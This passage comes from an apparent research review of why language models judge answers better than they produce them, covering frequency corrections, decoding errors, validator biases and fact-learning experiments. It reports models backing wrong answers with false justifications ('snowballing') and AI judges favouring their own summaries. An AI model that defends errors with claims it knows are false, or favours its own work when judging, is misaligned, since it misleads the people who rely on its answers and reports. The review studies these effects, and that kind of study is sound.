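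Comparisons of generators with validators usually use open questions without listed options, so competition between wordings remains a problem. An answer can also be improbable without rival wordings, because people seldom have reason to mention it. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), the older model GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct sentence "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu and colleagues conclude that probabilities reveal grammatical knowledge only when the sentences being compared mean nearly the same thing. Candidate answers to an open question are rarely that close in meaning.

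Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested the effect of rarity. He gave 17 models pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Small models did better when he compared the probabilities of the two sentences than when he asked which was better. For several larger models, asking worked far better, which Pasternak suspected was because models seldom emphasize words unprompted. He then replaced the capitals and italics with random symbols, which are rarer still. Accuracy fell under both methods, but proportionally more when he compared probabilities, and the number of cases in which asking was significantly better more than doubled.

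This supports the view that part of the conflict between answers and verdicts is an artifact of frequency. Answers and verdicts could still depend on separate abilities, since Pasternak allows that probabilities and verdicts may test different things, much as speaking and understanding do in people.

### A formula connecting answers and verdicts

Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) identify what should match verdicts, if raw probabilities should not, for an idealized agent whose answers and verdicts come from the same beliefs. They assume that every candidate is either right or wrong, which leaves out partly correct answers.

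The agent may be unsure which answers are right. Let S be one possible set of right answers, and p(S) the probability the agent gives to that set. For "name a noble gas", one set might hold all seven noble gases and another might omit oganesson, a synthetic element that few people ever mention. The validator's probability for an answer y adds up the sets that include it:

p_V(y) = sum of p(S) over the sets that contain y

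When the agent generates an answer, it picks from a set. Let π(y | S) be the probability that it picks y if S is the true set. This is zero when y is not in S, because the agent never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. The generator is then a *mixture*, an average over the sets weighted by how probable each one is:

p_G(y) = sum of p(S) × π(y | S) over the sets that contain y

Now suppose someone asks the agent for a wrong answer. It picks y with probability π′(y | S), which is zero when y is in S:

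p_G′(y) = sum of p(S) × π′(y | S) over the sets that do not contain y

Let a be the average probability of picking y as a right answer, given that y is right, and b the average probability of picking it as a wrong answer, given that it is wrong. As long as p_V(y) is strictly between 0 and 1, the definitions give

p_G(y) = p_V(y) × a

p_G′(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) × b

Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

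p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [ p_G(y) / p_G′(y) ] × r, where r = b / a

The left side is the odds that the validator outputs yes. The theorem holds for any agent of this kind, whatever its beliefs, because r includes everything the other terms leave out. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on r, which nobody can calculate for a real model, since that would require averaging over every possible set of right answers.

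Rodriguez and colleagues set r to 1. They reason that a rare word is rare whether the agent offers it as a right answer or as a wrong one, so a and b should be similar. Taking logarithms then gives the *frequency-corrected* generator score:

log p_G(y) − log p_G′(y)

An r of 1 is implausible. There are seven noble gases and countless things that are not noble gases, so any one right answer should usually get a larger share of the probability than any one wrong answer, and r should be well below 1. This barely affects the ranking of answers to one question if r is about the same for every candidate, but r may vary. When asked for something that is not a noble gas, a model may give a higher probability to a tempting mistake such as hydrogen than to an absurd one such as "sofa". Candidates that look plausible would then have a higher r, and the corrected score would rank them too low.

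Here is how the correction works with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio | Implied probability of "yes" if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.50 | 0.005 | 100 | 99% |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 99% |
| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 9% |

Hydrogen's raw probability is 20 times oganesson's, although oganesson is a noble gas and hydrogen is not. The ratios are equal for helium and oganesson and far lower for hydrogen. If r were 0.01 for all three, the implied probability of "yes" would drop to 50% for helium and oganesson and 0.1% for hydrogen, but the order would be the same.

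### Correcting the scores without training

Rodriguez and colleagues try two versions of the correction on real models. One follows the theorem and estimates p_G′ by prompting the model for a wrong answer. The other, which takes less compute, subtracts the log probability the model gives the answer without the question, much as Holtzman and colleagues did.

They test both on following instructions, writing Python functions and naming members of a category. Other language models wrote many of the candidate answers, so the tests include answers the tested model might rarely produce. The table gives each score's correlation with the model's own verdicts and its AUROC, which is the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (50% for random guessing).

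| Generator score | Instructions: AUROC | Instructions: correlation | Coding: AUROC | Coding: correlation | Categories: AUROC | Categories: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 57.5% | 16.3 | 65.7% | 34.1 | 66.9% | 31.5 |
| Minus score with no question | 81.0% | 44.0 | 72.9% | 22.4 | 77.7% | 50.0 |
| Minus score when asked for a wrong answer | 64.5% | 25.3 | 71.1% | 38.5 | 81.2% | 48.0 |

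Without any training, the AUROC of the raw score for following instructions rises from little better than guessing to 81.0%. Rodriguez and colleagues write that both corrections improve both measures on every task, but their table shows that on coding, subtracting the score computed without the question lowers the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4, although it raises the AUROC.

The largest improvement also comes from the correction that needs less computation, which the theorem supports only indirectly. The version that follows the theorem raises the AUROC on instructions by only seven points. Rodriguez and colleagues expected p_G′ to be the hardest quantity to estimate, because developers do not focus on training models to give wrong answers.

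Some of the gain on instructions may come from correcting for length. When a prompt asks for an email with at least 10 placeholders, a short email with only a few gets a higher raw score than a longer one that follows the instruction. Subtracting the score an answer gets without the question cancels much of the raw score's penalty for length. The paper does not include a comparison with a score averaged over length, which would help show how much of the gain comes from length.

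The coding test has a different weakness. To make the correct solutions unlikely, Rodriguez and colleagues put every variable name in them into capitals. This introduces the kind of rarity that the correction removes. If the incorrect solutions kept ordinary names, as in the paper's printed example, a model could also learn in training that capitals indicate correctness.

### Training on the corrected scores

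FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment) trains the generator to follow the validator, the reverse of the main RankAlign method. For each pair of candidate answers to a question, it uses the same kind of loss as RankAlign to push the generator's corrected scores into the same order as the validator's ranking. It also uses labelled examples to train the generator to write correct answers and the validator to judge answers. It discards any pair where an available label conflicts with the validator's ranking.

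The table compares the untrained model, ordinary training on the labels, RankAlign, and the better of FLORA's two versions on each measure. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the correlation. Every row uses corrected scores at test time.

| Task and model | Untrained | Labels only | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9b | 78.2% / 35.5 | 74.4% / 29.5 | 74.9% / 29.9 | 85.1% / 62.8 |
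| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3% / 21.5 | 73.1% / 24.1 | 75.4% / 32.8 | 79.6% / 44.7 |
| Coding, Gemma-4-31b | 72.9% / 22.4 | 84.5% / 28.5 | 86.9% / 40.9 | 94.2% / 76.3 |
| Coding, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7% / 30.4 | 94.1% / 56.3 | 90.2% / 69.5 | 88.9% / 68.5 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9b | 81.2% / 48.0 | 88.1% / 64.0 | 91.6% / 75.2 | 92.5% / 73.8 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5% / 42.9 | 82.6% / 48.6 | 88.2% / 70.4 | 88.2% / 69.4 |

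FLORA clearly helps on instructions and on coding with the larger model. On categories, it does about as well as RankAlign. On coding with Qwen, training on the labels alone gives a higher AUROC than FLORA does. The results also depend on the version of FLORA, since on instructions with Gemma, the version that prompts for wrong answers reduced the AUROC to 60.8%, well below the untrained model's.

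The coding correlation of 22.4 for untrained Gemma was calculated with the correction that lowered it. With the other correction, the correlation would start at 38.5 and rise by about 38 points to 76.3, instead of by 54.

To find out how much the correction contributes during training, Rodriguez and colleagues removed it from the loss but kept it at test time. The AUROC fell by about six points on both instructions and coding and by less than two on categories. The correlation fell by 16.1 points on coding, but by only 1.7 on instructions and 0.7 on categories, where nearly all of the improvement remained.

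The validator's accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, rising from 71.4% to 88.3% on coding for Gemma. On categories it fell by up to 2.5 points, within the margin of error. However, all these results concern how a model scores a fixed list of candidates. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that a model writes better answers under greedy decoding, and a model can rank rare candidates better without changing its first choice.

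### How much of the gap is due to frequency

The untrained models give the clearest estimate of the correction's effect, because their weights are the same before and after it. On instructions, the correction removes essentially the whole difference between generator and validator. It raises the generator's AUROC from 57.5% to 81.0% with the better corrected score (78.2% in the paper's main comparison), against 78.4% for the validator. On categories, it removes about half the difference, raising the generator from 66.9% to 81.2%, against 94.9% for the validator. On coding, it removes a little under a third, raising the generator from 65.7% to 72.9%, against 90.8%.

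These shares are rough, since they use the better correction for each task and may include effects of length. They also describe only how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones. Two scores can do that equally well while making different mistakes, and the correlations suggest that these two make different mistakes. Even at the highest corrected correlation, 50.0 on categories, one score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Frequency can explain much of why raw answer probabilities look worse than verdicts, but a good deal of disagreement about individual answers remains.

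## Effects of sampling and of how the judging question is put

Frequency affects how a model scores an answer it reads. When the model writes the answer itself, an unlucky sample or an early mistake can also produce text that its validator will reject. The validator's verdict can also depend on the wording of the question, the order of the options, and chance.

### Random slips

Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution, and at every step it assigns 99.9% probability to a good token and 0.1% to one that ruins the solution. At temperature 1, the chance of sampling a good token every time is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so about 18% of solutions fail even though the good token is far more likely at every step. With 1,000-token solutions, about 63% fail.

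Greedy decoding would never fail in this example. Lowering the temperature also reduces failures, because a temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.5, the fatal token's chance falls to about one in a million, and only 0.02% of the 200-token solutions fail. The example is simplified, since real models can sometimes detect a wrong step and recover.

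Slips make selection gain harder to interpret. In this example, a perfect validator would raise accuracy from 82% to 100%, but so would greedy decoding without a validator. A gain over sampled answers is therefore weak evidence that judging adds information, unless the selected answers are also more accurate than the greedy answer.

### Committing to an answer too early

A model can also go wrong without any randomness, by stating an answer before working it out. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. The product is 9685, and in a separate conversation GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "snowballing" for errors like this, in which a model justifies a wrong answer with a claim that it rejects when asked separately.

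They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions and gave them to ChatGPT and GPT-4 with greedy decoding. When a model answered wrongly, they extracted the false claim from its explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers: ChatGPT | Wrong answers: GPT-4 | False claims rejected: ChatGPT | False claims rejected: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
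| Is this number prime? | Yes | 67.8% | 74.8% | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | No | 30.6% | 87.0% | 64.1% | 74.3% |
| Do these flights connect two given cities? | No | 82.0% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 94.3% |

(The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT's rejections on the senator questions, but its counts, 98 out of 153, give 64.1%.)

Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that models of this type cannot do enough computation in one step to settle such questions, so the first token will often be wrong. The model then stays consistent with what it has already written, so it gives a false reason to support a wrong answer.

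The error rates exaggerate how often this happens. GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time on average, far more than the 50% expected from guessing. This is possible because every question in a set has the same right answer, so a model that habitually opens with the wrong word for that set fails nearly all of its questions.

The rejection rates have a similar weakness. The extracted claims are all false, so a validator that always answered "no" would reject every one, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models rejected true claims. The validator's question was also easier than the original one. A model may be able to work out that 13 does not divide 9677 but not that 9677 is prime, so rejecting the explanation does not show that it could answer the original question correctly.

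There is stronger evidence that most of the wrong answers come from committing to an answer too early. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 barely changed the error rates, but when Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", average errors fell from 60.1% to 9.4% for ChatGPT and from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4. Even then, 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Frontier models now usually reason before answering, so the original error rates are a poor guide to theirs, but these models can still commit to a mistake partway through their reasoning.

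### When the most probable answer is a bad one

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, but searching more thoroughly for it can make the output worse. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) reports this for machine translation. It compares greedy decoding with *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step, and with an exact search that always finds the most probable translation.

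Exact search is feasible because adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the program can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one it has found. Stahlberg and Byrne used all three methods to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
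|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search with 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was no text at all. In a hypothetical example, if a model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.08%. If the model gives stopping immediately a probability of 0.1%, the empty translation is more probable, even though it would appear only about once in a thousand samples.

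A larger model also gave the empty translation the highest score for 25.8% of sentences. Dividing the score by length corrected the translation lengths, but exact search then reached a BLEU of 36.4 on the subset of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne tried it, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, describes a milder form of the same problem, in which quality peaks with 10 candidates and drops with more because the translations become too short.

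These were specialized translation models, so the percentages may not apply to current language models. But the arithmetic applies to any model that writes token by token. If a validator rejects the most probable string, that is weak evidence of a conflict, because the generator may almost never write that string. It is safer to draw many samples, group those that mean the same thing, and use the most common answer.

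### Separating slips from early commitment

Researchers can separate these causes by comparing a model's greedy answer with repeated samples and with *forced restarts*, in which they cut the answer off before the mistake and make the model continue differently.

| Greedy answer | Repeated samples | After a restart | Likely cause of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Mostly right | Not needed | Random slip |
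| Wrong | Mostly right | Right | Greedy decoding took a bad early token |
| Wrong | Mostly wrong | Right | Early commitment |
| Wrong | Mostly wrong | Wrong | Something other than sampling or commitment |

If the error survives greedy decoding, random sampling did not cause it, but early commitment still might have.

A restart must not supply the answer, because if a researcher replaces "No" with "Yes", the model may defend "Yes" just as readily, whether or not that answer is right. A fairer test removes the answer and asks for the working first, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues did. Most of the wrong answers in their study belong in the third row of the table.

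### Validators that lean towards yes or no

Validators that accept nearly everything are a practical problem in education software. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested validators on model-written feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The validators accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Suppose 60% of the feedback is valid, and take those limits as the actual rates. The validator then accepts 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 75%, or about 88% of it, so anyone who trusted the verdicts would greatly overestimate the generator. If a small human-labelled sample reveals the validator's two acceptance rates, a for valid answers and b for invalid ones, the true share of valid answers is

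q = (share accepted − b) / (a − b)

Here that gives (0.876 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.6. *Beyond Consensus* uses a more elaborate regression for the same purpose and reduces the largest error in its estimates to 1.2%. This corrects the average but does not identify which verdicts are wrong.

Other work suggests the opposite bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. In English, replacing a choice such as "Valid" or "Void" with a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no", regardless of what "no" means in context.

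Braun's counts do not support that conclusion well. The original choice always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option could have produced the shift. A better test compares "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" with "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A consistent model says yes to exactly one of these, so half of all its answers should be yes. By this test, four of the models lean towards yes in his English data (60% to 65% of answers) and GPT-4o hardly leans at all (49%), though some models may have trouble with the word "disagree". In Polish all five lean towards yes, while in German the direction varies.

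A validator's lean therefore depends on the model, language and wording, and researchers have to measure it for each prompt they use.

### The order of the options

Asking the validator to choose between two answers avoids a bias towards saying yes, but it introduces a bias towards the answer in one position. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave models pairs of news summaries in both orders. GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time when the order was swapped, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

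If one option really is better, a validator that changes its choice with the order must be wrong in one of the two orders. Its accuracy over both orders can then be at most

1 − (reversal rate / 2)

A reversal rate of 89% limits accuracy to 55.5%, little better than guessing.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) shows that newer validators still have this problem. On LLMBar, a test of how well models judge instruction-following, the small Qwen3-1.7B reversed 32% of its verdicts, and versions of the stronger MiniMax model reversed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Across eight validators, the more accurate ones tended to reverse fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.957), though this is partly automatic because every reversal lowers accuracy.

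A reversal rate for one task may not apply to another. On one of Panickssery and colleagues' two summary datasets, GPT-4 reversed 8.8% of its choices when asked which summary it preferred, but 38.3% when asked which one it had written. Its 95.3% agreement on Li and colleagues' trivia questions, where the two options appeared in random order, implies that it would have reversed its choice on fewer than about one pair in ten. The order of the options probably matters most when the validator has little other basis for choosing.

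Researchers can run both orders and average the probabilities. If they run only one order, chosen at random, the preference favours neither side on average, but individual judgments can still be wrong because of it.

### Verdicts that change on repetition

A validator can give different verdicts on the same question. If it gives "yes" a probability of 60%, sampling produces "no" 40% of the time. Researchers can avoid this variation by reading the probability directly if the validator answers immediately. If it reasons first, each run may follow a different line of reasoning, so they have to repeat the whole process.

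The amount of variation depends heavily on the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most stable of the three models tested on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, but it gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found much steadier ratings from two small models. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 92.3% of the time. But LLaMA-3-8B agreed less with human raters. On mathematics, its scores had almost no correlation with theirs (0.026), compared with 0.506 for Qwen2.5-7B.

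Voting can remove some of this noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models judge each of 29 tasks 50 times. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. For a single question, 11 votes reach that probability if the validator returns its usual verdict about 73% of the time.

However, the usual verdict may be wrong, and more votes from the same validator will only confirm it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated how strongly the errors of voting validators were correlated. For juries made up only of Qwen3 models, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972. With K votes and a correlation of ρ, the vote is worth roughly

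K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.95, 11 votes are worth about 1.05. MiniMax juries had correlations of about 0.7, at which 11 votes are worth about 1.4.

### A preference for its own text

Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether models prefer their own writing. They took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had each model choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. A score of 0.5 means no preference. GPT-4 scored 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 scored 0.582 and 0.431, and Llama 2 scored close to 0.5 on both.

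GPT-4 may have written better summaries, and the experiment did not control for quality. Panickssery and colleagues argue that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to identify its own XSUM summaries, its recognition score rose from 0.535 to 0.896 and its preference for them from 0.582 to 0.898.

Those two scores may also match closely because the training taught GPT-3.5 to give the same answer to any question comparing two summaries. The control experiments are consistent with this. A version trained on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer summary scored 0.169 on recognition and 0.188 on preference on that dataset, although it was trained for neither. Swapping the author labels on the summaries gives more direct evidence. When the labels named the wrong author, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM, but only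 from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail.

Later work that controls for quality finds a smaller effect. A weak validator may approve its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the error, in which case it would also approve a similar wrong answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each model with others of similar ability. On the mathematics problems of MATH500, the correction removed 98.8% of the measured self-preference on average and left five of 11 models with a self-preference at or below zero. Qwen2.5-72B still showed a self-preference of 20.0%, down from 54.1%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, most of the models still showed a significant self-preference.

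*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten more recent models. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated their own work significantly higher than others', while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated theirs significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for confounders. Labels that mark a text as the judge's own or another's can still bias the judge in either direction, so it makes sense to hide the author's identity.

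### Asking for a judgment or reading probabilities

A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned a rule of grammar can ask it about a sentence, or can compare the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether these methods agree. They used six models, three kinds of prompt and four tasks:

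- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible word, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

Reading the model's probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking the model. Models that did better than chance when asked about single sentences did better still when shown both sentences together. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word.

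Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities may reflect what it has learned, while its replies also depend on how well it can report that knowledge. If so, a wrong verdict does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. A dispute about GPT-3 illustrates this. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that one group asked GPT-3 models directly whether sentences were grammatical, and found low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards answering yes. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) used the same sentences but arranged them in matched pairs and compared their probabilities. The models it tested did nearly perfectly on most constructions.

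Asking a model which sentence is better sometimes works better than comparing the probabilities it assigns. In Hu and Levy's small test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence 60% of the time by probability and 80% when asked. In Pasternak's 2026 tests of emphasis, some larger models also did far better when asked. The best result was 95.3%, from Gemma 4 31B choosing between two sentences. Questions about one sentence at a time gave the weakest results, which fell to around chance when random symbols marked the emphasis. The results of asking can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the model sees one candidate or two.

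When a model gives a verdict, it also does not seem to be reporting its own probabilities. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models. If a model could read its own probabilities, its replies should predict those probabilities better than they predict a nearly identical model's. They found no evidence of this, although asking the model and measuring its probabilities were both accurate methods. Failing to find an effect is not conclusive, but the result fits the view that generating and judging are partly separate abilities.

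### Which gaps these effects can explain

These effects can account for much of the conflict in agreement tests, which usually rely on one answer and one verdict. Changing only the form of the judging question brought Alpaca-30B's agreement on trivia down almost to chance. But a bias towards answering yes and a preference for the model's own text can't explain why models reject their own answers. Both make a validator accept more of the generator's answers, which hides conflict.

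A validator's tendency to say no can produce a positive accuracy gap when most of the answers are wrong, but a tendency to say yes cannot. This is a reason to trust a positive gap more when the validator accepts most of the right answers and rejects the wrong ones.

Sampling and question wording are least able to explain the results of Rodriguez and colleagues' 2026 experiments with fixed lists of candidates. The models did not write the candidates during the test, so random slips and early commitment could not affect the scores. The validator saw one candidate at a time and the researchers read its probabilities directly, which rules out order effects and random variation between runs. A constant lean towards yes would raise every candidate's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. On coding and categories, the validator still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than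 the generator did, even with a correction for frequency. A poorly worded judging question would most likely make the validator look worse, so better wording might widen those gaps.

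## How training produces recognition before recall

The gaps that remain after these corrections may come from training. This is hard to study with real facts, because researchers rarely know how often each one appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore trained models on invented facts and tracked recall and recognition separately. They measured recognition by whether a model accepted the true version of a fact and rejected a false one.

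### Learning an invented fact

They created 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One medical fact is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Ten sentences stated each fact in different words. They trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

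The training data never included the test questions, which took three forms:

- *Producing:* What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?
- *Accepting:* Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?
- *Rejecting:* Is Hoibalbali the cure for malaria?

All eight models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them. At some points in training, recognition was well above chance while recall was near zero. With more training, both improved and the gap usually closed, although Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end.

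The training loss, the average penalty for giving the next token a low probability, did not reveal the gap, because it could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. For example, if the right answer's probability rises from 1% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the loss on the right answer falls from 4.6 to 1.2, but greedy decoding still produces the wrong answer.

Recognition may come first partly because the rejection questions are easy. They pair an invented cure with a real disease, so a model could pass just by learning that the two invented names appear together. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because the question of whether an invented drug cures some other invented disease has no definite answer. Asking the model to choose between two invented cures for the same disease would have had a definite answer and been harder.

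Davidson and colleagues suggest that their result explains why Song and colleagues found almost no benefit from verdicts on trivia. They think Song's models had seen the facts often enough for recall to catch up with recognition. But even the largest model got most of the questions wrong, so this can't be the whole explanation unless that model had hardly seen most of the facts it got wrong.

### Training on something else

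Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and levelled off. The plateau was higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. The loss on the original sentences rose as recall collapsed, and it kept rising while recognition held fairly steady.

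Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, found a similar pattern with real facts. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, its recall on a set of trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed. They examined 300 answers that had been right before the training and were now marked wrong. The problem was format or excess length in 77.3% of them, and adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. Most of the apparent loss of recall was therefore a measurement artifact.

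This explanation fits the invented facts less well, because Davidson and colleagues' grader searched each answer for the right name, so extra words did not make an answer wrong. However, a general decline in the models' ability to answer open questions could have contributed to the collapse. The researchers did not fully test for this, because their check on other questions counted any answer as correct if it was not the invented one.

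A model may still hold facts even after a real collapse in recall. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies that overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined.

Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that affects all the old facts together. Suppose a model gives a score of 5 to the right answer, 3 to a wrong answer of the same kind, and 0 to answers of the kind it is now learning. If training adds 6 to every answer of the new kind, the model will produce one of those, but the right old answer still scores higher than the wrong old one. At the worst point of the collapse, a simplified version of their model still ranked the right answer first among answers of its own kind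 for most of the facts in A. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift shrinks and recall of the old ones partly returns.

Palit and colleagues did not have their models judge answers, but a shared shift of this sort could damage recall while leaving a model able to tell right answers from similar wrong ones.

### Accepting both the old fact and the new one

To update a fact, Davidson and colleagues put a new answer into all ten sentences and trained the models only on these. The models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both the new and the old. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was false, so the training never directly taught the models to reject it. Accepting both answers can be correct, since a disease can have two cures, but it is a mistake for facts with only one right answer, such as who a country's current president is.

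A test for the same effect in frontier models used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. Each false claim gave a song the wrong rank for a given week. If the song had held that rank in a nearby week, the odds that GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash would reject the claim were about 40% lower than for a random song from the top 10. The effect was strongest for songs that had held the rank one week before or after. Gemini 3 Flash confused the given week with earlier and later weeks about equally often, so the cause may be a vague memory for dates rather than a failure to discard old facts.

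### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Researchers can't control how often a frontier model has seen a fact, but some facts appear in public text far more than others. Davidson and colleagues asked frontier models about S&P 500 closing prices, which get wide coverage, National Basketball Association scores, which get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which get very little. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024. To make false versions of these facts, they changed prices by up to 2%, scores by up to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers by up to 20.

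Models often could neither recall nor recognize older, less covered facts. They could recognize but not recall facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with the most coverage. For lottery numbers, recall remained worse than recognition, even for recent years.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagreed about a score and one was right, the model would accept the right score and reject the wrong one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), assuming the two verdicts are independent.

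But the gap between these figures is partly due to guessing. A model can often get a yes-or-no question right by luck, and can hardly ever guess an exact score. Suppose it recognizes a share k of the facts and says yes to the rest at some rate g. Then

share of right answers accepted = k + (1 − k) × g

share of wrong answers rejected = k + (1 − k) × (1 − g)

Adding these two shares gives 1 + k, so k is their sum minus 1, regardless of how much the model leans towards yes. For the 2013 scores, k is 0.80 + 0.88 − 1, or 68%. Recognition is still 18 points higher than recall, but this gap is smaller than the 34-point gap between the model's average verdict accuracy and its recall.

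The last column of this table gives the same estimate for the paper's averages over all three kinds of fact.

| Model | Produced right answer | Accepted right answer | Rejected wrong answer | Estimated share recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | Below zero |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
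| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

For five of the six models, recognition and recall now differ by five points or less. The sixth, GPT 5.4 Nano, gave verdicts that were worse than guessing, and this simple calculation cannot explain why. Recognition and recall can still differ more for particular years and subjects, as they do for basketball in 2013, but the averages give little evidence that these models recognize many more facts than they recall.

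### Smaller models and more reasoning

Davidson and colleagues report that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. Average verdict accuracy exceeded recall by 28 points for GPT 5.4, 33 for Mini and 39 for Nano. In the Gemini family, the gap grew from 18 points in the largest model to 31 in the smallest.

A loss of knowledge would widen these gaps even if it affected recall and recognition equally, because recall can fall to zero while guessing keeps verdict accuracy near 50%. Once verdict accuracy is corrected for guessing, the gap does not widen in either family. GPT 5.4 Nano also refused many of the open questions, which lowered its recall, but no model refused to give a verdict.

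More reasoning did not close the gap either. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left its recall at 45%. The model accepted more right answers (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%, down from 64%). Recall hardly changed in the other models.

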